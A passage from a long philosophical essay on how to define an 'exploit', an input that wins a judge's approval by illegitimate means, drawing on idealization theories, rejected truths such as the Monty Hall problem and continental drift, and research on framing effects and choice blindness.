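David Enoch raised a more basic difficulty in *Why idealize?* (2005), which Sobel sets out and tries to answer in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). We replace a watch's flat battery because there is a correct time and the watch may not show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason. Similarly, if a person's desires are what make things good for them, it is unclear why we should prefer the desires they would have after some improvement to the ones they have now. Enoch suspects that philosophers begin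 with actual desires, see that these give absurd results, and then idealize to remove the absurdities, which assumes they already know which results are right. The treatment of Denny and Ernesto above does seem to follow this pattern.

Sobel replies by describing a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester has people cleanse their palates, makes sure they are equally hungry for each flavour, and varies the order in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first spoonful. The test can also be double-blind. These precautions aim to establish what each flavour tastes like to that person, without assuming that one flavour is the right one to prefer. In Sobel's view, informed desires have a similar claim to authority. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she imagines, which differs from the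 one she would get.

Sobel's reply works well for the flawed plan, because the committee that approved it wanted the error-free plan they thought they had read. But the reply only justifies improving how accurately someone understands an option. Ernesto may know exactly what cutting off his hand would be like, and that may be why he can't do it. The reply gives no reason to prefer his calm verdict to his terrified one.

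Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But according to Sobel, Enoch had conceded in the original paper that the challenge does not count against people who offer idealization as a replacement for our ordinary, confused ideas about value. Someone defining "exploit" is arguably offering such a replacement, since the word has no settled ordinary meaning that the definition must match, though they still have to say why the replacement is useful.

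### Could anyone be fully informed?

Fifteen years before defending idealization, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information version of it was unworkable. To compare the lives a person might lead, an idealized judge needs to know what each is like from the inside, and some of that knowledge comes only from living it. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the argument by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, distinguishes two ways the judge might get it. The judge could live the lives one after another, but then the earlier lives would affect how the later ones felt. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had several kisses can't find out what the next would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. The judge could instead forget each life before starting the next. This would keep the experiences fresh, but the verdicts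 would in effect come from different people and might conflict.

Gwern answers that the argument works only if the idealized judge must never make a mistake, and that no moral system could meet this demand. A judge who has lived ten lives and remembers them imperfectly may still compare them better than someone who has lived one.

Connie Rosati raised two related objections in 1995, according to a review by Norlin (1995). The first is that people may have no reason to care what their informed selves want. A tactless woman's informed self would need empathy she lacks to understand how much it hurts her friends when she points out their faults. Without that empathy, she may not care what her informed self recommends, much as a person who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would enjoy it. The second objection is that the informed self may be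 impossible. Fully appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different sort of character from fully appreciating a life of cheerful obtuseness. A judge able to appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer either.

*Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes a case that causes trouble even if full information is possible. A person's informed self converts to a religion, which the facts permit but do not require. The convert thinks it would be good for the actual person to convert too, but the actual person finds this unreasonable. The example resembles the two friends and their books, since another informed self with the same facts might not have converted. Peter Railton had proposed that the informed self should say what the actual person ought to want, not just what it wants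 for itself. That helps with expensive wine, which an expert enjoys but an untrained drinker would waste. It doesn't help here, because the convert sincerely recommends conversion.

The best reply to Rosati and to Sobel's earlier paper is to require less than full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to knowing all there is to know, not to knowing all that the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) likewise requires only accurate information about the options and considered judgment, and lets the amount vary with the person and the choice. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers the complaint about alien advisors by counting people's personal ideals among the things that motivate them. The tactless woman may wish that she were kinder, which would give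 her a reason to listen to her advisor.

These replies make R(x, P) humanly attainable again. They also make it easier for two reasonable procedures to differ, because different people may gather different information in a week.

### Accepting more than one answer

We may hope that almost every careful procedure leads a given person to roughly the same values, and that the order in which they read books matters only if they stop reading too soon. Nobody has shown this, and Carlsmith notes that we would still have to say which procedures we expect to converge. One reader of the essay added that people who are unsure of their values risk little by betting on convergence, but those with firm convictions could lose something they care about by deferring to a process that turns out to be arbitrary.

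A more cautious policy is to use only the verdicts on which many procedures agree:

- if R(x, P) = approve for every reasonable P, the judge's reflective verdict is "approve";
- if R(x, P) = reject for every reasonable P, it is "reject";
- otherwise it is undetermined.

Economists have a version of this for ordinary choices. In Bernheim and Rangel's approach, as Fumagalli describes it, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice changes with irrelevant features of the situation, the approach leaves open which option is better, unless the person demonstrably misunderstood the options. The approach can still be informative. If a shopper would pay between $8 and $12 for a lamp, depending on how the shop describes it, we can't say exactly what the lamp is worth to them, but we can say that $5 is a bargain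 and $20 is too much.

Carlsmith expects something similar for values. He thinks none of his plausible idealized selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they differ about the mirrors. The policy's weak point is that it depends on which procedures count as "reasonable". If brainwashing counts, the procedures will agree on almost nothing, but excluding it requires some of the judgments that the policy was supposed to let us avoid.

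We could also treat the disagreement as ordinary vagueness. Some people are bald even though nobody can say how many hairs a bald person may have. A commenter on Gwern's summary makes this point about comparing lives, and suggests that two lives may be incomparable if some of a person's informed selves recommend one and some the other. This seems right for many close calls, but it fits the two friends less well. People who disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald usually agree that he is a borderline case, whereas each of the friends thinks the answer is clear.

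Carlsmith instead treats a person's idealized selves as advisors. The person can listen to many of them, but choosing which to trust is partly a decision about who to become rather than a discovery of who they already were. This makes it harder to judge whether an input was an exploit, because the input may have changed the person who is choosing.

### A standard with no final verdict

The philosopher Crispin Wright developed a notion that avoids having to say where reflection stops. In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Wright calls a statement superassertible if some warrant for it, meaning a justification good enough for asserting it, would survive any amount of further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. Let W(p, s) mean that statement p is warranted in a state of information s. Then p is superassertible if

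there is an attainable s such that W(p, s), and W(p, s′) for every s′ that improves on s.

The condition covers every improvement and doesn't single out a last one, so we don't have to choose between a thousand years and a billion. It also doesn't presuppose a fact beyond all justification. Perhaps all it takes for a joke to be funny is that the judgment that it is funny would hold up, by the standards we use for jokes, however much more we learned about it. Wright thought that truth in some subjects might consist in this. In other subjects, a claim can be true without meeting the condition. It either rained or didn't on a given hill on a given morning a million years ago, but there may be no evidence left to warrant a belief either way.

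The gambler who thought that black was due shows the advantage of this notion over repeated review. The gambler's rule passed every review, but it would not survive a record of a million spins, in which black follows six reds no more often than usual. Nineteenth-century physicists had a warrant for the aether, and that warrant did not survive either. The aether case also shows why the notion can't define an exploit by itself, because honest evidence that misleads loses its force under scrutiny just as a trick does. We would also have to ask whether the input provided a warrant when the judge approved it.

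For values, most of the difficulty returns when we specify W. If a claim is warranted whenever the reader finds it convincing, then "strangers matter as much as family" stays warranted forever for the friend who read book A first, and its denial stays warranted forever for the other. Both claims would be superassertible, so superassertibility couldn't stand in for truth. Wright's condition includes scrutiny of where a warrant came from, and either friend might reasonably doubt their view on learning that reading the books in the other order would have reversed it. If that doubt removes the warrant for both claims, neither is superassertible and the question has no determinate answer. If it doesn't, the friends need a common standard of warrant, and finding one is much like finding a privileged procedure.

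### Where reasonable procedures agree

A procedure counts as reasonable if it gives the judge accurate information about the input and how it worked, leaves time to use that information, and doesn't let the input control the review. These conditions rest on value judgments, but they are fairly undemanding.

A judge rejects the trigger phrase under every such procedure, whether the reflection is vivid or calm, alone or with others. A judge who understands that a string of words caused the approval does not see the string as a reason to approve.

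The verdict on the flawed plan is also determinate, if the procedure goes on long enough to find the error. Shorter procedures may still approve the plan, but only because they miss a fact, and the plan fails to meet the judge's own aims whichever procedure the judge uses.

Whether different kinds of reflection agree about the selected brief depends on its subject. If the brief argues that a bridge is safe, a judge who also sees the discarded drafts and the engineers' reports can reach a verdict on the bridge that other well-informed procedures will share. Judges may still disagree about whether the brief's true statements should have persuaded anyone, because they can differ on how far a sender's motives should count against accurate evidence. If the brief argues that the town should value quiet above growth, even the verdict on that claim may depend on the procedure.

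Whether the novel counts as an adversarial input is undetermined, because the answer depends on the reflection procedure. An altruist who reads the novel becomes an egoist and endorses the change, but one who reads only a summary probably stays an altruist and is glad to have avoided the novel. Carlsmith uses the same example to ask how we could tell insight from mind-hacking. Ruling out any review that the input controls doesn't settle the matter, because the egoist and the altruist disagree about whether the novel controls its readers or teaches them something.

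The verdict on the unwelcome truth should be determinate, since the claim is true and the evidence for it is good. Procedures that make the judge weigh the evidence by standards that have worked elsewhere will tend to converge on accepting it. A procedure that let the judge's present convictions override the evidence would lead the judge to reject the claim every time, though that judge's week of careful thought might feel no different from anyone else's.

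## Truths that people rejected on reflection

A week of careful thought has led many competent people to reject claims that later turned out to be true. Their mistakes make trouble for any definition of an exploit that relies on reflection. The counterexample has this form:

- a claim p is true, and x is a good argument for it;
- competent people consider x and reject it, using methods they would recommend to anyone;
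- so someone whom x had won over, and who then reflected as those people did, would have given up p and decided that x should not have persuaded them.

An input must win approval to count as an exploit, so someone who rejects x from the start has not been exploited. But suppose x is a good argument that a person accepts on Monday and, on reflection, rejects by Friday. Then J(x, c) = approve and R(x, P) = reject, so the test marks a good argument as an exploit.

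Mathematics and geology supply the clearest cases, because there we can find out afterwards how well the reflection went.

### Ten thousand letters about three doors

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine Parade, answered a reader's question about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers you door 2 instead. Vos Savant advised switching, because door 1 has a 1/3 chance of winning and door 2 has a 2/3 chance. According to Priceonomics, she received more than 10,000 letters over the following months, and many academics were outraged.

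Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, gave a reason for his rebuke in a letter reprinted in Today I Found Out's *The Story Behind the Most Heated, Controversial, and Downright Toxic Debate* (2024). He argued that once the host shows that one door is a loser, each of the other two has a probability of 1/2, because there is no reason for either to be more likely. Leonard Mlodinow grants that 50/50 seems self-evident when two doors are left, in a passage from *The Drunkard's Walk* that Gonzaga University reproduces. A computer scientist recalled on the blog Computational Complexity (2017) that several colleagues had also believed it at first.

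To see who was right, imagine 300 games in which you always pick door 1 and the car is behind each door 100 times.

| Car is behind | Games | Door 3 opened by a host who always shows a goat | Door 3 opened by a host who picks door 2 or 3 blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Door 2 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Door 3 | 100 | 0 | 50 (the car appears) |

The host who always shows a goat opens door 3 in 150 games. The car is behind door 2 in 100 of them, so switching wins 2/3 of the time. Sachs's answer is correct for the blind host, because doors 1 and 2 win equally often once we leave out the 50 games in which he reveals the car. Sachs had ignored how the host chose the door.

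A careful critic could have objected that the question never says outright that the host must show a goat and offer the switch. Sachs instead complained about the public's lack of mathematical skills.

Vos Savant returned to the puzzle in later columns, including those of 17 February and 7 July 1991, which Herb Weiner quotes in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*. Playing the game, which a child can do with three cups and a coin, changed more minds than further argument did. According to Abakcus, vos Savant asked schoolteachers to try it with their classes, and the pupils' results were close to unanimous. Over two years, agreement with her rose from 8% to 56% among general readers and from 35% to 71% among academics. Sachs wrote again to admit the mistake. If these percentages come from her mail, they describe people who cared enough to write, not readers in general. Even so, 29% of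 the academics still did not agree with her after two years.

### Continents that moved

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. In his 1915 book, he pointed out that the coasts on either side of the Atlantic fit together and have matching rocks and fossils. Geologists debated the idea for years. Several speakers attacked it at a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists in New York, and most American geologists continued to reject it until the 1960s, when magnetic surveys of the seabed showed new crust spreading outwards from mid-ocean ridges.

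The experts who rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift had better reasons than the stubbornness that popular legend attributes to them. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents along, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener's estimate of how fast Greenland was moving was also much too high.

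The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that American geologists resisted the theory largely because it clashed with their ideas of how to do geology. She also argues that better mechanisms for drift had been proposed by the end of the 1920s, including Arthur Holmes's slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust. This weakens the explanation that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what drove it.

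Suppose Wegener's book had convinced a geologist, whose colleagues then pointed out that the forces it proposed were too weak to move continents. The geologist might well have said that the book should not have persuaded anyone. That would have been a fair criticism of the chapter on forces, but the geologist would have been wrong to reject the claim that continents move. People can still argue over whether the evidence in 1926 was strong enough to require belief. If it wasn't, the critics were reasonable to withhold belief, but that would not make Wegener's case a trick.

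### A speed limit for multiplication

The method of multiplication that children learn at school takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. People long thought nothing could be faster, until a 23-year-old, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a better method in 1960. Scientific American illustrates it with 12 × 34. The school method needs four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba needs only three:

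1 × 3 = 3,  2 × 4 = 8,  (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21.

Subtracting the first two products from the third leaves 10, the sum of the two products that Karatsuba's method avoids computing separately. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. The method avoids more multiplications when the numbers are long.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-digit integers in close to n log n steps, and conjectured that an algorithm could do it in n log n. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, by Harvey and van der Hoeven, presents one that does. A research magazine reported the result under the headline *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019).

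Experts had widely believed that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n-digit integers takes about n log n steps, according to *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². The improvement is negligible in practice, but it goes below the supposed limit. Harvey wrote two weeks later that most of the other astonishing results OpenAI released with this one "were at least supposed to be true", but that the new bound was "utterly ridiculous". After studying the argument for those two weeks, Harvey found it plausible.

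This case fits the counterexample less neatly than the other two. The experts had thought for decades about whether a faster algorithm existed and concluded that it probably didn't, but nobody had shown them a good argument that it did. Such a strong expectation can easily determine how people treat a later argument. Harvey took the claim seriously because it came from a company with a record of serious work. Experts might not have read the same pages from an unknown amateur.

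In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed another surprise from the same release as the multiplication result: a result in quantum computing that was the opposite of what most researchers had expected.

### Proofs that nobody has to find convincing

Mathematicians can now accept a proof without relying on whether it convinces them. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Lean is a language for writing such proofs.

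When Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second without sleep would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

- experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis;
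- dozens of people had compiled the code without errors;
- two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement; and
- several separate programs had checked the proof, including two that come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

None of the four depends on anyone's finding the argument persuasive. The statement looks forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas afterwards.

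First impressions of such proofs can be badly wrong. The same OpenAI release contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that the text felt like the work of someone on psychedelics and called its central construction "alien craziness". But the proof had a Lean certificate, and within weeks Moshkovitz was lecturing on how it worked. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) accepted a proof of a conjecture that bears Aaronson's name before understanding it, because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through the argument. An attempted proof from 2019, which Aaronson had blogged about, had turned out to be fallacious.

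People still have to check that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, warns that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that an outsider rebuilt the formal proof of a later result on the Fourier transform and substituted a false statement with an exponent of 1/3, which the software rejected. Judging whether a short statement is the right one is much easier than judging millions of lines of argument, but it still takes human judgment.

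OpenAI's release also contained mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of mathematics. A reader judging by feel could therefore have rejected the alien proof and accepted the one with the sign error.

### Two errors, and the price of a stricter test

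A test for exploits can wrongly flag a truth or miss an exploit. A stricter test usually misses fewer exploits but wrongly flags more truths.

Suppose a judge has to sort 1,000 sound arguments from 1,000 exploits. A sound argument survives any one review with probability 0.9, and an exploit with probability 0.5. The reviews are independent, and an argument passes only if it survives all of them.

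| Number of reviews | Sound arguments marked as exploits | Exploits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 190 | 250 |
| 4 | 344 | 63 |
| 10 | 651 | 1 |

Ten reviews stop almost every exploit, but they also reject about two-thirds of the sound arguments. A judge who rejected everything would never fall for the trigger phrase, but would also reject the unwelcome truth. How strict a judge should be depends on which mistake would do more harm. Someone approving the release of a dangerous machine might choose ten reviews, while someone choosing a book to read might be happy with one.

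The judge can avoid this trade-off by using the reviews better. A rule that passes any argument surviving at least 70 of 100 independent reviews would sort nearly all 2,000 correctly, because sound arguments survive about 90 and exploits about 50. But this works only if a typical review favours the truth. When vos Savant's column appeared, only 8% of general readers agreed with it. If each review had an 8% chance of accepting her answer, about eight in a hundred would accept it, and the judge would reject the right answer more confidently than before.

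### Longer, better informed, or undecided

More time, the obvious remedy, didn't do much by itself in these cases. Geologists had about half a century to think about continental drift, and the experts on multiplication had 55 years after Schönhage and Strassen's paper. Their views changed when they got something new, such as a seabed survey or an actual algorithm.

We could insist that reflection continue until it reaches the truth. Call this procedure T, and let y be the correct verdict on x. Then R(x, T) = y by definition, and x is an exploit if

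J(x, c) = approve, but y ≠ approve.

This is the classifier's definition again, because "long enough" depends on an external standard. It accepts vos Savant's answer, continental drift and the faster algorithm. But a geologist in 1926 could not have used it, because judging whether the reflection had gone on long enough required knowing whether the continents had moved. For a question of value with no y to reach, the instruction gives no stopping point.

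Better information would have helped the geologists, who had no magnetic maps of the ocean floor. Most of vos Savant's critics already had the information they needed and reasoned badly from it. The results of a few hundred games did persuade many of them, but those results nearly give the answer. If the reflecting judge gets only the information available in 1926, the test may still reject continental drift, but if the judge gets everything that anyone will ever find out, that information includes the answer. Wright's superassertibility depends on all future information, which is why it could vindicate Wegener only in retrospect.

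Suspending judgment looks more promising, and it worked for one expert. For decades, many computer scientists were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, meaning roughly that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers can be done in little more than n² steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls doubting them because there was no strong argument for 2, although there was none against it either. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4.

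But people suspend judgment only when they notice a reason to. Sachs felt sure and had an argument. Suspending judgment can also lead to worse results when someone has to act. A contestant who can't decide between Sachs and vos Savant still has to open a door. Choosing between the two remaining doors by coin toss wins half the time, while switching wins two-thirds of the time.

### Refusing arguments that one cannot answer

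Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on Slate Star Codex) defends people who refuse to be persuaded by an argument even when they can't say what is wrong with it. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a series of cosmic catastrophes, and found the case obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, as did the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and the cycle continued as he read more.

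Reading other cranks changed Alexander's mind. Their theories also convinced him, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that his sense of conviction was worthless in ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

This follows from the rule that multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of the evidence. For a convincing argument, the strength is

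(chance that a true argument convinces me) ÷ (chance that a false one does).

If 90% of true arguments about the Bronze Age and 90% of false ones convince an amateur, the fraction is 90/90, or 1, and a convincing argument should not change the amateur's belief. If 90% of the true arguments but only 10% of the false ones convince an archaeologist, the fraction is 9, and the same argument should change the archaeologist's belief a great deal.

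Alexander's discovery about the cranks is useful beyond ancient history because he didn't need to know which theory was true to make it. If five incompatible theories each convince a reader who meets them separately, the reader has been convinced by at least four false theories. The same check could work on values. A judge who finds the cases for several incompatible ways of life equally convincing, each while reading it, has evidence about how reliable their conviction is, even without knowing which way of life is best. The check can't show which of the arguments exploited the judge, or whether any did.

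Complete refusal is harder to justify. Alexander says he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that a clever argument about the Bronze Age was right. That refusal makes sense only if false arguments convince him exactly as often as true ones. If false arguments convinced him 60% of the time and true ones 90%, finding an argument convincing should still raise the odds that it is true by half. The policy also depends on deferring to the right people. A Parade reader who trusted mathematicians over the columnist on the Monty Hall problem would have won the car less often, and an amateur in 1930 who trusted American geologists would have wrongly rejected continental drift.

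But people who follow every argument that seems good will follow some terrible ones. A law student who commented on the essay had researched the history of American eugenics and found that nearly everyone involved made a very convincing case for compulsory sterilization. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. He gave no reasons, so we don't know whether he had an answer to those arguments or simply refused to go along with them.

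Alexander accepts that the habit has a drawback. People without it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Most people can wait until a new idea has survived some testing, as doctors wait for several studies before they change a treatment. This works only if some people risk adopting bad ideas and the rest eventually accept the ideas that pass the tests.

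Alexander's response also doesn't require anyone to decide whether an argument is an exploit. He would agree that the case for a new Bronze Age makes complete sense, but keep his existing beliefs. A geologist in 1926 could have treated Wegener the same way, keeping the old theory without accusing him of a trick.

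## Judgments that change with wording, order or mood

Alexander distrusted his own sense of conviction because several theories that could not all be true had each convinced him. A more general way to catch a judge in this kind of contradiction is to ask the same question twice, changing only something that should make no difference, and see whether the verdict changes. This test requires neither an answer key nor long reflection.

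Let t be a change of this kind, and let t(x) be the input after the change. For example, t might replace a sentence with another that means the same, swap the order of two examples, or move a meeting from the morning to the end of a tiring day. (The first section counted all of these as circumstances, but here it is simpler to attach them to x.) The verdict is unstable under t if

J(x, c) ≠ J(t(x), c).

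If a judge gives different verdicts on x when only the wording, order or the judge's mood has changed, the reasons for and against x did not produce those verdicts alone, because they were the same both times. To define an exploit this way, we would list changes that should not matter and call x an exploit if the judge approves it but would not approve it after at least one of these changes.

People remember their first answer, so experimenters usually show x to one randomly chosen group and t(x) to another. They then measure the gap

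G(t) = |share who approve x − share who approve t(x)|.

A gap of zero doesn't show that the judges are stable. If everyone answers by tossing a coin, about half approve each version and the gap is close to zero, though any one person might well have answered differently. To measure this noise, we have to ask people the same question again, word for word. If 20% change their answer when the wording stays the same and 35% do when it changes, only the extra 15 points are evidence that the wording matters.

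### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the country acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

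The gap is 50 percentage points so, assuming the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. In a later version of the theory, which Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, describes, the value of gaining n is n^0.88. Leaving out the theory's adjustments to the probabilities, this gives

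saving 200 for certain: 200^0.88 ≈ 106;
a 1/3 chance of saving 600: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93.

The certain option looks better. For losses, the same exponent gives

losing 400 for certain: 400^0.88 ≈ 195;
a 2/3 chance of losing 600: 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186.

Now the certain option looks worse. (The theory also counts a loss as roughly twice as bad as an equal gain is good, but that doubles both of the last two figures and doesn't change which is larger.)

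Tversky and Kahneman compared the result to viewing mountains from different places. If one peak looks higher from the road and another looks higher from the ridge, a walker knows that at least one impression is wrong, even without a map. This is why the stability test is attractive for judgments that have no answer key. But Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that the choice between the two programmes has no objective standard comparable to a mountain's true height.

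Sometimes comparing two versions of a problem does show which answer to give up. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, students made two choices at once. Most took a certain gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most also took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750. This pair was chosen by 73% of students, and the opposite pair by only 3%. Tversky and Kahneman then combined each pair into a single gamble for a new group. The popular pair became a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair became a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. All 86 students chose the second gamble, which is better whether they win or lose. The disease problem has no third version that settles which answer to give up. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people want their choice not to depend on the wording but often don't know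 which choice to abandon.

The effect has replicated well, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% chose it when it was described as a loss. *Online panels in social science research* reports corresponding shares of 73.7% and 41.0% among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and having seen the problem before did not change the size of the effect.

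### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. The order influenced all three groups to a similar degree, despite the philosophers' training in careful argument.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. In their *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects rated versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment that most philosophers know well. In one version, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a side track, where it kills one person. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Each participant rated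 the actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

The share of participants who gave both actions the same rating was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first. Most people disapprove of the push in either position, but their view of the switch is less settled, and after condemning the push they tend to condemn the switch too.

Half the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order influenced them just as much. It also influenced philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or that they had held a stable opinion before the study.

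The same participants answered versions of the disease problem. The table shows the share who chose the certain option in the first version they saw, next to the earlier results.

| Participants | "Saved" | "Die" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's students | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| More than 40 studies, as Kühberger reports | 63% | 41% | 22 |
| Philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study | 68% | 21% | 47 |
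| Other academics in the same study | 57% | 17% | 40 |

The difference between philosophers and other academics was not statistically significant.

The later study did not replicate a more worrying result from 2012, that order affected whether philosophers endorsed a general principle. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who saw the switch case before the push case endorsed the doctrine of double effect (that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect), compared with 46% of those who saw the push case first. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, not a significant difference. So order reliably changes what philosophers say about particular cases, but whether it changes their principles is less clear.

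Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found one case where moral philosophers may do better than other people. In that case, Carl can divert a shark from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that Carl should divert the shark when the question mentioned the swimmers being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. The difference among philosophers was not significant. The wording of a disease-type problem still affected philosophers' judgments. Horvath and Wiegmann doubt that anyone could predict by reflection alone which effects philosophers will resist.

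These studies show that neither knowing about an effect nor being told to think harder is enough to remove it. But fifteen seconds is a short time to think, and none of the studies shows what philosophers would say after long discussion.

### Stress and hunger

The evidence on mood is less consistent. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) gave the disease problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries in the spring of 2020 (*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*). The effect of wording was larger than in earlier replications. It was also larger among people who reported more stress, but this is a correlation, so stress may not be the cause. In the earlier experiments they review, good moods sometimes removed the effect, sometimes increased it and sometimes made no difference.

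In the most famous study of fatigue and hunger, published in 2011, Shai Danziger and two colleagues reported that Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Hunger and fatigue may not explain the whole pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the order of the cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that sensible planning could also produce part of the pattern, because favourable rulings take longer and a judge might avoid starting a long case just before the break.

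The stability test compares verdicts on x with verdicts on t(x), but the judges heard different cases before and after lunch. Hunger may still have affected their verdicts, but the fall from 65% to zero doesn't show by how much.

### Explaining a choice that someone else made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues studied what happens when an experimenter secretly swaps a person's answer. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their first experiment. Participants looked at two photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive one, and then received the chosen photograph and explained their choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by mentioning features that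 only the rejected face had.

Judging which of two strangers is more attractive has low stakes, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, surveyed people about moral principles and issues then in the news. They used a magic trick with the paper survey to reverse two of each participant's answers. When participants discussed their answers afterwards, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

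Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains. People also come to like the swapped-in option better immediately afterwards.

These experiments are a bigger problem for reflective endorsement than for the stability test. Hall's participants could give good and apparently sincere reasons for an opinion that was "theirs" only because of a trick with paper. Many would presumably have said they endorsed it if asked. But reflective endorsement requires them to know about the trick, and they didn't. Missing a reversal on a survey also doesn't show that a person has no moral views. People rarely have to check whether a form still says what they wrote on it, and 31% of participants caught both changes.

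### Training a program to steer people

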